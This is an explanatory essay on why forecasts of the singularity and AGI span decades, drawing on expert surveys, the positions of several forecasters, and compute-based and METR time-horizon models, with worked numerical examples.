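# Why forecasts of the singularity's date span such a wide range

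## What is being dated, and how wide are the ranges?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which artificial intelligence (AI) surpasses human intelligence and technological change outruns human prediction or control. Writers have been predicting its date for decades without agreeing. As of late 2026, some researchers expect the decisive steps in 2027 and others expect them in the 2040s, while one forecaster gives a 10% chance that they are more than a century away.

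The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. The futurist David Wood traces its later use in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann remarked that accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction author and professor of computer science, used the word in 1983 to argue that nobody can see past the arrival of minds greater than our own. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), meant a period of very fast change in which people merge with their technology. Wood himself defines it as a radical break in human history that is set off by AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people, lasts a decade at most, and has an outcome that is practically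 impossible to foresee. Singularity University uses the word more loosely, for changes such as digital photography replacing film.

Most forecasters date a step towards the singularity rather than the singularity itself. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all cognitive work at human level, but each author sets a different standard for it. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* which argued that existing systems already qualify. Ord would set the standard a little higher, and he prefers to forecast "transformative AI", which he defines by its effects. It would be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and it would double the rate of scientific and technological progress.

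The intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. It lies between AGI and superintelligence, which is all-round ability far beyond that of humans. The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning in the early 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all such activities would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones again. The wait for the singularity is therefore the sum of two unknowns, the wait for AGI and the further wait for superintelligence. Wood treats them separately in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*. Kurzweil puts sixteen years between human-level AI and his Singularity, but Wood thinks nobody can rule out a gap of months or weeks.

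### How to read a timeline

People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. The best ones give a probability for every year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives arrival a 50% chance. The 80% interval runs from the date by which that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%, so there is a one-in-five chance that arrival falls outside the interval.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, is a good example because he publishes his whole probability curve. In the version that Ord reproduced in 2026, the target was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The interval therefore began three years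 before the median and ended more than twenty years after it. The curve is right-skewed, meaning that it has a long tail of late dates and its peak comes before its median. Ord also divided the probability by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later.

The skew is common to forecasts of this kind because an event that has not happened yet cannot arrive before today, while nothing limits how late it can be. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AGI has a 7% chance of arriving in any year if it has not arrived already. The chance that it still has not arrived after t years is 0.93^t, which falls to 90% after about a year and a half, 50% after nine and a half years, and 10% after nearly 32. The 80% interval is about thirty years wide, even though the yearly odds are known exactly and no forecasters disagree. Some of the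 width in real timelines therefore comes from chance in when the event happens.

A single named year hides all this, and the best-known case is *AI 2027*. By the time the scenario appeared in 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members of the team had later medians, and the post suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Many news outlets still reported it as a precise prediction, as Ord complains.

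### The published ranges

Vinge claimed at the start of a 1993 essay that "within thirty years" people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil gives two dates. He says that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that in 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025). David Honigmann, reviewing a later Kurzweil book in *The Spectator*, points out that both dates were already in Kurzweil's 2005 book. Most later forecasters attach probabilities instead, as Wood does in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*. The AI Futures Project did so again on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), which moved the project's dates sharply earlier.

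| Forecaster | What the forecast dates | Date or range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence | Within thirty years, so by 2023 | Transpolitica |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005 and since | Human-level AI; then the Singularity, as a merger of people and machines | 2029; then 2045 | Honigmann |
| David Wood, 2022 | AGI | About 10% by 2030, about 50% by 2050 | Transpolitica |
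| Ege Erdil, reported 2026 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Forethought |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, reported 2026 | AGI | On average about 5 years away, down from about 50 only five years before | Forethought |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI, in his sense above | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Forethought |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, reported 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Peak 2028, median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
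| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that replaces a company's whole human research staff; then AI that automates all white-collar work | First step likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down; 35–65% chance of the second before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |

Kokotajlo's figures in Ord's essay were out of date by the end of autumn. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the findings of four researchers who had spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of AI models themselves. The AI Futures Project inferred a speed-up from these findings that even its model's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance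 under three months earlier. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, moved his median forecast for the automated research staff from about 2030 to 2027.

Many people who read the same report were not persuaded by the 2027 forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the 2027 date for automated research at under 50%, though "not so far under". The forecast is serious and comes from people with a track record, but it rests heavily on a report whose most important evidence Anthropic redacted as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. Mother Jones quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR asking for far more and better data. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to the kind of measurement such forecasts rely on. He reads figures from OpenAI and Google as showing that AI systems manage much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than benchmark trends suggest, and that the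 gap is growing.

The same team had moved the other way a year earlier, when its new model, in December 2025, put full automation of coding some three to five years later than the old one had. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributed much of the change to a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, while Kokotajlo himself said "around 2030". By April 2026 his median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly more.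 These dates refer to different milestones, so they do not form a single series. Still, much of the lengthening in 2025 and most of the shortening in 2026 came from revised estimates of how much AI helps AI research, and those revisions alone were enough to shift the central date by years.

### Two kinds of width

When readers hear that forecasts "range over decades", they often confuse the spread between forecasters with the width of a single forecaster's own distribution. On the numbers above, the individual distributions are wider than the spread between forecasters. Kokotajlo, a leading short-timelines figure, had a median of 2030, and Erdil, a leading long-timelines figure, had a median of 2045, fifteen years later. Kokotajlo's own 80% interval covers more than twenty-three years, and Ord's covers ninety-seven.

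Older forecasts show the same pattern. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil each drew a curve for the year in which AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but Forethought's chart of the three curves shows that they overlap a good deal and have the same skewed shape, stretched by different amounts. The research group Epoch AI collected leading estimates for transformative AI that same year, and every one had an 80% interval at least fifty years wide. Some forecasts are much narrower. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly no later than 2030.

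The law of total variance separates the two widths. If several forecasts count equally, the variance of the pooled forecast equals the average variance of the individual forecasts plus the variance of their means. When waiting times are right-skewed, it makes sense to use their logarithms in this calculation so that a few very late dates don't dominate the result.

In a second example, also with invented numbers, three forecasters have medians of 5, 10 and 20 years from now, and each has an 80% interval running from a quarter of the median to four times the median. Pooling their forecasts gives an 80% interval of about 2 to 48 years. If all three came to accept the middle forecast, the interval would shrink only to 2.5 to 40 years, because almost four-fifths of the pooled variance comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, which agreement wouldn't remove.

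In practice, the spread between forecasters and the width of each forecaster's own range affect each other. Ord holds that lasting disagreement among well-informed people is itself a reason for each of them to widen their own distribution. Some apparent disagreement also comes from emphasis. Two people may have the same distribution in mind, but the one worried about early arrival quotes the 10% chance of it happening soon, while the more cautious one quotes the likelier ten to twenty years.

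The remaining disagreement has proved hard to settle by comparing forecasters' accuracy. The AI Futures Project ran a forecasting survey with about 400 entrants, whose median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that entrants who expected such AI by 2030 predicted the next year's test scores no better or worse than those who expected it later.

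### The explanation under examination

A common explanation for the wide ranges is that the future of research is unpredictable and that the date depends on what people choose to do. Wood's book *The Singularity Principles* comes closest to stating both parts, though in different places. The chapters cited here come from that book, which Di Berardo (2022) announces in a piece of the same name that introduces Wood as co-chair of the Millennium Project's UK node.

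Wood calls the timing of research "inherently unpredictable." In Wood's example, researchers have an agreed list of seven things that human minds can do and AI cannot, and they set out to supply one of them. They might fall short because the problem was harder than it looked, succeed and still have six to do, or find that the fix also solves several of the others because the items were never independent. Nobody can say beforehand which will happen, and the three cases imply very different dates. Transpolitica therefore warns against insisting either that AGI cannot come before some date, such as 2030, or that it must have come by some date, such as 2065.

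Wood criticizes dates like Kurzweil's 2045 as "timescale determinism". That date usually comes from estimating the computing power of a human brain and projecting the falling price of computing until a $1,000 machine matches all human brains combined. Wood replies that the shrinking of transistors has slowed, that software matters as much as hardware and does not improve along a smooth curve, and that one breakthrough can lead to many others, as neural networks did around 2012. He compares confidence in a narrow range of dates to that of the Bible scholars who expected the rapture in 1843. Kurzweil can fairly answer that 2029, his date for human-level AI, has not come yet and looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005. But he kept his dates unchanged while the average forecast on Metaculus moved about 45 years earlier, and a forecast that no news can change does not account for uncertainty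 at all.

Wood gives less support for the second half. He argues that progress needs a stable and supportive society, which war, pandemic, revolution or economic collapse could take away. He adds that fixed dates encourage fatalism in people who ought to be trying to shape how AGI arrives. These points mostly concern misfortune rather than a decision to go slower or faster. Later writers are more direct. Zvi observes that if companies or governments act together to limit the pace, "these timelines become longer". In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture increasingly determine how AI will go, and that forecasters are much worse at predicting these than at extrapolating technical trends.

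Human choices widen the range of forecast dates only if they are hard to predict, since a choice that everybody could foresee would move the date without widening the range. The forecaster must also have allowed for those choices. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so uncertainty about whether anyone will order one cannot account for any of the range around that date.

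The candidate explanations for the width, several of which could hold at once, are these:

1. Forecasters date different things, or answer differently worded questions, and so appear to disagree more than they do.
2. They trust different evidence and different models. Where growth is exponential, a small difference in the assumed rate moves the date by years.
3. Nobody can foresee when the missing discoveries will come, or how many are missing.
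4. Progress depends on money and computing power, whose supply could swell or dry up.
5. Governments and companies may slow the work or push it on, and wars or other disasters may interrupt it.
6. Waiting times have long tails, so even a forecaster who knew the yearly odds would have to give a wide range.

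## How much of the spread comes from definitions and survey wording?

Forecasters often use one word for different things, so some of their disagreement about dates is only apparent. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related thresholds. One requires AI that can do most economically valuable work. Another requires AI that matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a third requires AI that can automate nearly all AI research. The choice of definition also affects whether existing systems qualify as AGI. GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 on a definition built from psychologists' tests of ten human abilities, whereas the *Nature* article mentioned earlier counts existing systems as AGI.

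A forecasting site such as Metaculus needs concrete criteria, because somebody must eventually rule on whether the event has happened. Such criteria are usually easier to meet than the broad idea behind them. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes these sites' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

The step from AGI to the singularity adds years. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of machines first outperforming people at every task, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Given those answers, a forecast for superintelligence could be a decade or two later than one for human-level AI, even if the two forecasters agreed about how AI would progress.

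### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of advanced AI into three stages. In the first, a system with the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. In the second, people use it in common products and workflows. In the third, it measurably changes productivity, labor markets, national security or the balance of power between countries. Computer scientists usually forecast the first stage and economists the third. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

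For both to be right, the lag between the first stage and the third must be about fifteen years, and people disagree about that too. Fifteen years would be quick compared with the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help speed its own deployment. An economist who expects a fifteen-year lag and a researcher who expects a two-year lag have a real disagreement about the world, even if they agree on when the capability will exist.

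The stages also explain less than one might expect about why the forecasts compared earlier differ, because Kurzweil's 2029, Wood's 2050 and Kokotajlo's 2030 all refer mainly to what AI will be able to do. If these forecasters are using different definitions, the definitions differ in how capable the AI has to be.

### Two questions that should have had similar answers

The best evidence on wording comes from the same 2023 survey, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which was published in full in October 2025. In October 2023, they surveyed researchers who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. The team put most questions to random subsets of the respondents so they could test whether small changes in a question changed the answers.

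Two survey questions were about human-level AI. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The other was about full automation of labor, which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers." For both questions, respondents were to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

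An occupation is either a complex task or a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too, so full automation should become possible no later than HLMI. The answers came out the other way round:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (1,714 respondents) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (774 respondents) | 2037 | 2116 |

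The gap at the 50% mark is 69 years, compared with 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 in the 2022 survey, so it is not a fluke of one sample. Measured from 2023, the wait for a 10% chance is three and a half times as long when the question is about occupations, and the wait for a 50% chance is nearly four times as long.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. If so, it would be a neat example of their own three stages. But the instruction to think about feasibility rules that reading out. They also describe HLMI as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and a much lower bar. With that wording the two questions would be far apart in meaning, and a large gap would be no surprise. With the wording that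 the respondents actually saw, it is very surprising. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text and human researchers checked it.)

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about full automation, respondents had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then think of a job likely to be among the last automated. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than people asked about "every task" in the abstract. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than they are under the definitions.

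As a third way to estimate a date, the team asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they joined it, then extrapolated that rate of progress. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years from the HLMI question and far below the 93 years from the question about occupations. This offers only modest support for the earlier date, because the projection covers single areas of AI and does not allow for acceleration.

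### Giving people the year or giving them the probability

The answer format also mattered. For HLMI, half the respondents estimated its likelihood within 10, 20 and 40 years (the *fixed-years* version). The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the *fixed-probabilities* version). Each version produces three points on a curve of probability over time, and a person with a settled view would give points on the same curve either way.

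The fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 17 years away, at about 2040, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away, at about 2057. That 17-year gap is larger than the ten to fifteen years that Sarma and colleagues give for framing effects. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Many respondents probably had no settled view. Only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive, and the whole survey took a median of 16 minutes. People working out an answer on the spot are easily influenced by the numbers the survey shows them. Grace and colleagues accept that effects this large are a reason not to treat even the averaged answer to any one question as an accurate guide. They cite a more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed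 by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked.

However, wording does not explain why the dates moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the survey's own web page, describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Yet the date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation from 2164 to 2116. Even the question format that produces later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022. The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals, up from two in 2022, but respondents from the original two held much the same opinions as the rest.

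### How thousands of answers become one date

The year 2047 is not the date that the middle respondent gave. To reach it, Grace and colleagues first fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times. It begins at zero and has a long right-hand tail, and it has two adjustable numbers, one for the shape and one for the scale, so that the curve can pass close to the three points. The team then averaged everybody's curves:

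F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to arrival within *t* years, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%.

This method gives extra influence to people who expect a very long wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one respondent's curve reaches 50% after 10 years, a second's reaches it after 20, and a third answers "never". Suppose the first two also expect the same odds every year, which is the simplest kind of gamma curve. The middle respondent's answer is 20 years, but the average reaches 50% only after 29 years, when the first respondent gives 87%, the second 63% and the third zero. The average can never rise above 67%. In the real survey, the team entered "never" as 100 million years, which has practically the same effect.

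An averaged curve mixes each respondent's own uncertainty with the differences between respondents, without showing which is larger. The narrow band around the curve in the published chart shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, but readers could easily mistake it for the uncertainty about when HLMI will arrive. The band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because four times as many people replied, and Grace and colleagues warn that the respondents had not moved closer together.

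### What remains when everybody dates the same thing

Forecasts differ by years even when the question is precise, which suggests that definitions and wording don't explain most of the spread. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, members of the public and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters") when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. METR's published measurements can settle this question. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

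The three groups nearly agreed about the near future. They expected the longest such tasks at the end of 2026 to take 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching eight hours would take little more than one further doubling, yet the groups differed by nine years about when that would happen. Since the definition was the same for everyone, their disagreement must mostly be about how fast progress will continue.

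Experts also differ among themselves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), by Murphy and colleagues at the same institute, reports on monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In figures reproduced by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the top quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one or substantially assist in solving one by 2040, and the bottom quarter gave 30%. Sarma and colleagues quote the same percentages but mention only solving, which is a harder target. People can interpret "substantially assist" differently, so definitions may account for some of this gap. Definitions have less to do with another gap in the same survey, where the top quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs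 in 2040 and the bottom quarter expected 10%.

Even a carefully worded survey question can be misreported. The institute also described several scenarios for 2030 and asked its experts what share of the panel would later pick each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid-progress scenario. The report first presented this as a 23% probability that the scenario would happen, and the institute corrected it after readers objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*. Wladawsky-Berger still repeated the uncorrected version the following month.

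Sarma and colleagues claim that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. They cite nobody for this in their summary, but a conversation between two Epoch AI researchers fits the description. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil agrees with his colleague that his timelines are about three times as long. Both were forecasting when annual US economic growth would exceed 5%, and Erdil's median at the time was 2055 to 2060, according to the unofficial *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. Erdil recalls a similar spread when he compared timelines with Cotra and Kokotajlo in 2023, with each person's timeline differing from the next by about a factor of three.

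Expressing all these gaps as ratios of waiting times makes it possible to compare them.

| What changes | What stays the same | Waiting times | Longest divided by shortest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks or occupations | The survey and the way of combining answers | 24 and 93 years | Nearly 4 | Grace and colleagues |
| Fixed probabilities or fixed years | The definition of HLMI | 17 and 34 years | 2 | Grace and colleagues |
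| The group answering | 80% success on eight-hour software tasks | About 2, 4 and 11 years | About 5 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| The researcher answering | US growth above 5% | About 30–35 years, and a third of that | About 3 | Epoch AI |

These are rough figures from very different exercises, and the group with the longest wait in the third row is the general public. Still, who is asked appears to matter about as much as how the question is worded. Better definitions would remove much of the confusion, but forecasts would still span decades. The HLMI question had a single definition, and its 10% and 50% dates were still twenty years apart.

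### The Kokotajlo–Erdil debate

In a more recent conversation, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, on 27 November. Patel summarizes their main remaining dispute as the chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He puts Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%.

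Their own words are a little different. Erdil gives "10-20%" over the next three years, to late 2029, for a *software-only singularity*, in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AIs use that supply so much more efficiently that they produce still better AIs, and the loop continues until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Kokotajlo says that full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. These differences in event and deadline are too small to explain a gap between 10–20% and more than 50%.

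Both men thought their probabilities did not differ hugely, although their dates sound far apart. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Another illustrative calculation shows how both impressions can be correct. If the odds are the same every year, a 15% chance over three years implies a median almost 13 years away, while a 50% chance implies a median three years away. A moderate disagreement about the next few years can therefore become a gap of about a decade when each side gives a single date.

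Percentages from different conversations are just as easy to misread. Eleven days earlier Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, had told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. His figure falls between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's, but it covers a much shorter period and uses a very demanding definition, so it does not represent a view midway between theirs.

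Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how research works. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give the software-only loop a high probability. Kokotajlo expects that once AI has taken over AI research, present weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse's *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* describes a study which found that the biggest past advances in algorithms depended on large increases in computing power. If that pattern holds, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would soon run short of computing power for experiments. They might instead find ways to learn more from each experiment, but nobody has yet seen enough automated research to know which will happen.

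## How do forecasting models arrive at ranges of decades?

Many quantitative forecasts of AI rest on a calculation simple enough to do by hand. The forecaster estimates how far AI still has to go and how fast it is moving, then divides one by the other:

arrival time = remaining distance / speed of progress

The best-known models differ mainly in how they measure the progress AI still has to make. Cotra used computing power, METR uses the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and the AI Futures Project combines several measures.

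### Why an uncertain speed gives a lopsided range

Suppose, as an invented example, that AI has 10 units of progress left to make. At one unit a year, that takes 10 years. If the forecaster is unsure of the speed by a factor of two in each direction, it could take as little as 5 years or as many as 20. The slow case adds ten years, while the fast case removes only five. This skews the range toward later dates, even before forecasters allow for chance or surprises.

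The distance is usually uncertain too. Suppose the 80% intervals for distance and speed each run from half the best guess to double it, and the two errors are unrelated. If the median arrival time is 10 years, its 80% interval then runs from about 3.8 to 27 years. (This assumes the logarithms of both quantities are normally distributed, so their variances add and the combined factor is 2 to the power √2, or about 2.7.) The same factor gives 11 to 80 years around a median of 30, but only 1.1 to 8 years around a median of 3. Someone who expects AGI soon should therefore have a narrower range in years, even if they know the speed no better.

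Kokotajlo's curve, which Forethought reproduced, is more lopsided than this. The early end of its 80% interval is a quarter of the median wait, while the late end is more than six times the median. Part of the reason, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that computing power and research staff will grow more slowly in later years. In the invented example, if every speed halves after the fifth year, the two later arrival times move from 10 and 20 years to 15 and 35, while the earliest stays at 5 because it comes before the slowdown.

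Progress in AI usually multiplies rather than adds, so modelers measure the distance in multiples. If AGI needs an amount R of something, today's best system has C, and the amount grows by a factor g each year, then

years to arrival = log(R/C) / log(g)

Because the forecast depends on the logarithm of the requirement, even large errors in the requirement move the date fairly little. If growth is tenfold a year, a requirement set a thousand times too low makes the forecast only three years too early. Errors in g matter more, because the whole wait is inversely proportional to g.

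### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra wrote a forecast for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Sarma and colleagues call it the most influential forecast based on computing power. Earlier writers, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, had compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. Cotra instead asked how much computing power it would take to train a system like the human brain.

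Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, needed three inputs. These were the computing power required to train it, growth in the computing power that developers use for training, and progress in algorithms, which lets developers get the same result with less computing. She combined the last two into *effective compute*, the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. She then compared the effective compute available in each year with the range of possible training requirements. Her median for transformative AI was about 2050, and she also gave substantial probability to the 2030s and 2040s.

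The effective compute required could not be observed, and it was uncertain by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). As an illustration with invented numbers, the requirement might lie between 10⁵ and 10¹⁵ times the current level, with 10¹⁰ as the best guess. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude every two years, the wait is 10, 20 or 30 years. A ten-billion-fold range in the requirement therefore produces a twenty-year range in the forecast. If effective compute instead grows by one order of magnitude every year, the waits fall to 5, 10 and 15 years, even though the estimates of the requirement are unchanged.

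Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Cotra's model assumed, and Sarma and colleagues report that analyses using newer trends give central estimates around 2030. Tom Davidson's later model kept her method of setting the requirement but added a feedback loop in which AI automates a growing share of research. With his original settings the model gave 2040, and with newer data it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project.

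The project considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, but the evidence for that is thin. In 1988 Moravec predicted AGI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Kurzweil's date of 2029 and the 2028 median of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, are still in the future. A more basic doubt is whether the computing needed to train a brain is a useful guide to the computing needed to train a machine built on other principles. Forecasters can now avoid the comparison by using data on what AI systems can do.

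### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

The most widely used data of this kind are time horizons, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they take skilled humans. An AI may finish such a task much faster than a person, so the horizon is not how long it can work alone.

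They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One that takes a person eight hours involves making a program for testing stock trades run thirty times faster. They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task, scored each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

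p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the system's time horizon.

The horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On a logarithmic scale they lie close to a straight line, doubling every 207 days. Kwa and colleagues extended that line to 167 hours, about a month of work, because an AI with such a horizon might pick up the background knowledge of a job much as a new employee does. Their central estimate for reaching that horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval only about two years wide.

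METR (2026) updated the measure in January with a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer. It estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. The forecast can be repeated with these figures, starting from a 16-hour horizon in March 2026. Reaching a 167-hour task takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings, and reaching a 2,000-hour task, a year of work, takes 7.0.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
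|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours, a month of work | 3.4 | 0.8 years, so early 2027 | 1.8 years, so early 2028 |
| 2,000 hours, a year of work | 7.0 | 1.7 years, so late 2027 | 3.8 years, so around the end of 2029 |

The starting point is at the limit of what METR can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks, so everything in the table is beyond the range of reliable data.

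Still, mistakes in measuring the horizon have surprisingly little effect on these dates. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modeling error had cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which is a third of a doubling, or one to two months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% matters more. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter, which adds roughly two to two and a half doublings, or six to seventeen months. The choice of which people to compare AI against matters even more. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. Measuring against the maintainers would add up to 4.2 doublings. Combining the two largest corrections, at the slower rate, moves the forecast date for the year-long task to about 2033.

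None of this produces a range of decades. For the 2,000-hour task to be twenty years away, each doubling would have to take nearly three years, more than five times as long as on the slower of METR's trends. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their two-year interval leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about whether it carries over to real work, which they write are "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) includes a similar caution about its projections of the 167-hour and 2,000-hour dates. It computes its bands by resampling the AI models on the chart 10,000 times, so they reflect only the variation among those models.

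### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project tries to put some of the missing uncertainty into the model. Its December 2025 version begins with METR's trend and asks when AI will reach the *automated coder* described earlier, able to replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. As the AI Futures Project explains, the calculation has several steps:

1. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an automated coder would need.
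2. The model converts that horizon into the effective compute needed to reach it.
3. It projects effective compute forward from the expected growth in computing power and human staff, and adds the work done by AI coders as they improve. Growth in computing power and staff slows in later years, while automation pushes the other way.
4. It repeats the calculation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, which gives a spread of dates instead of one.

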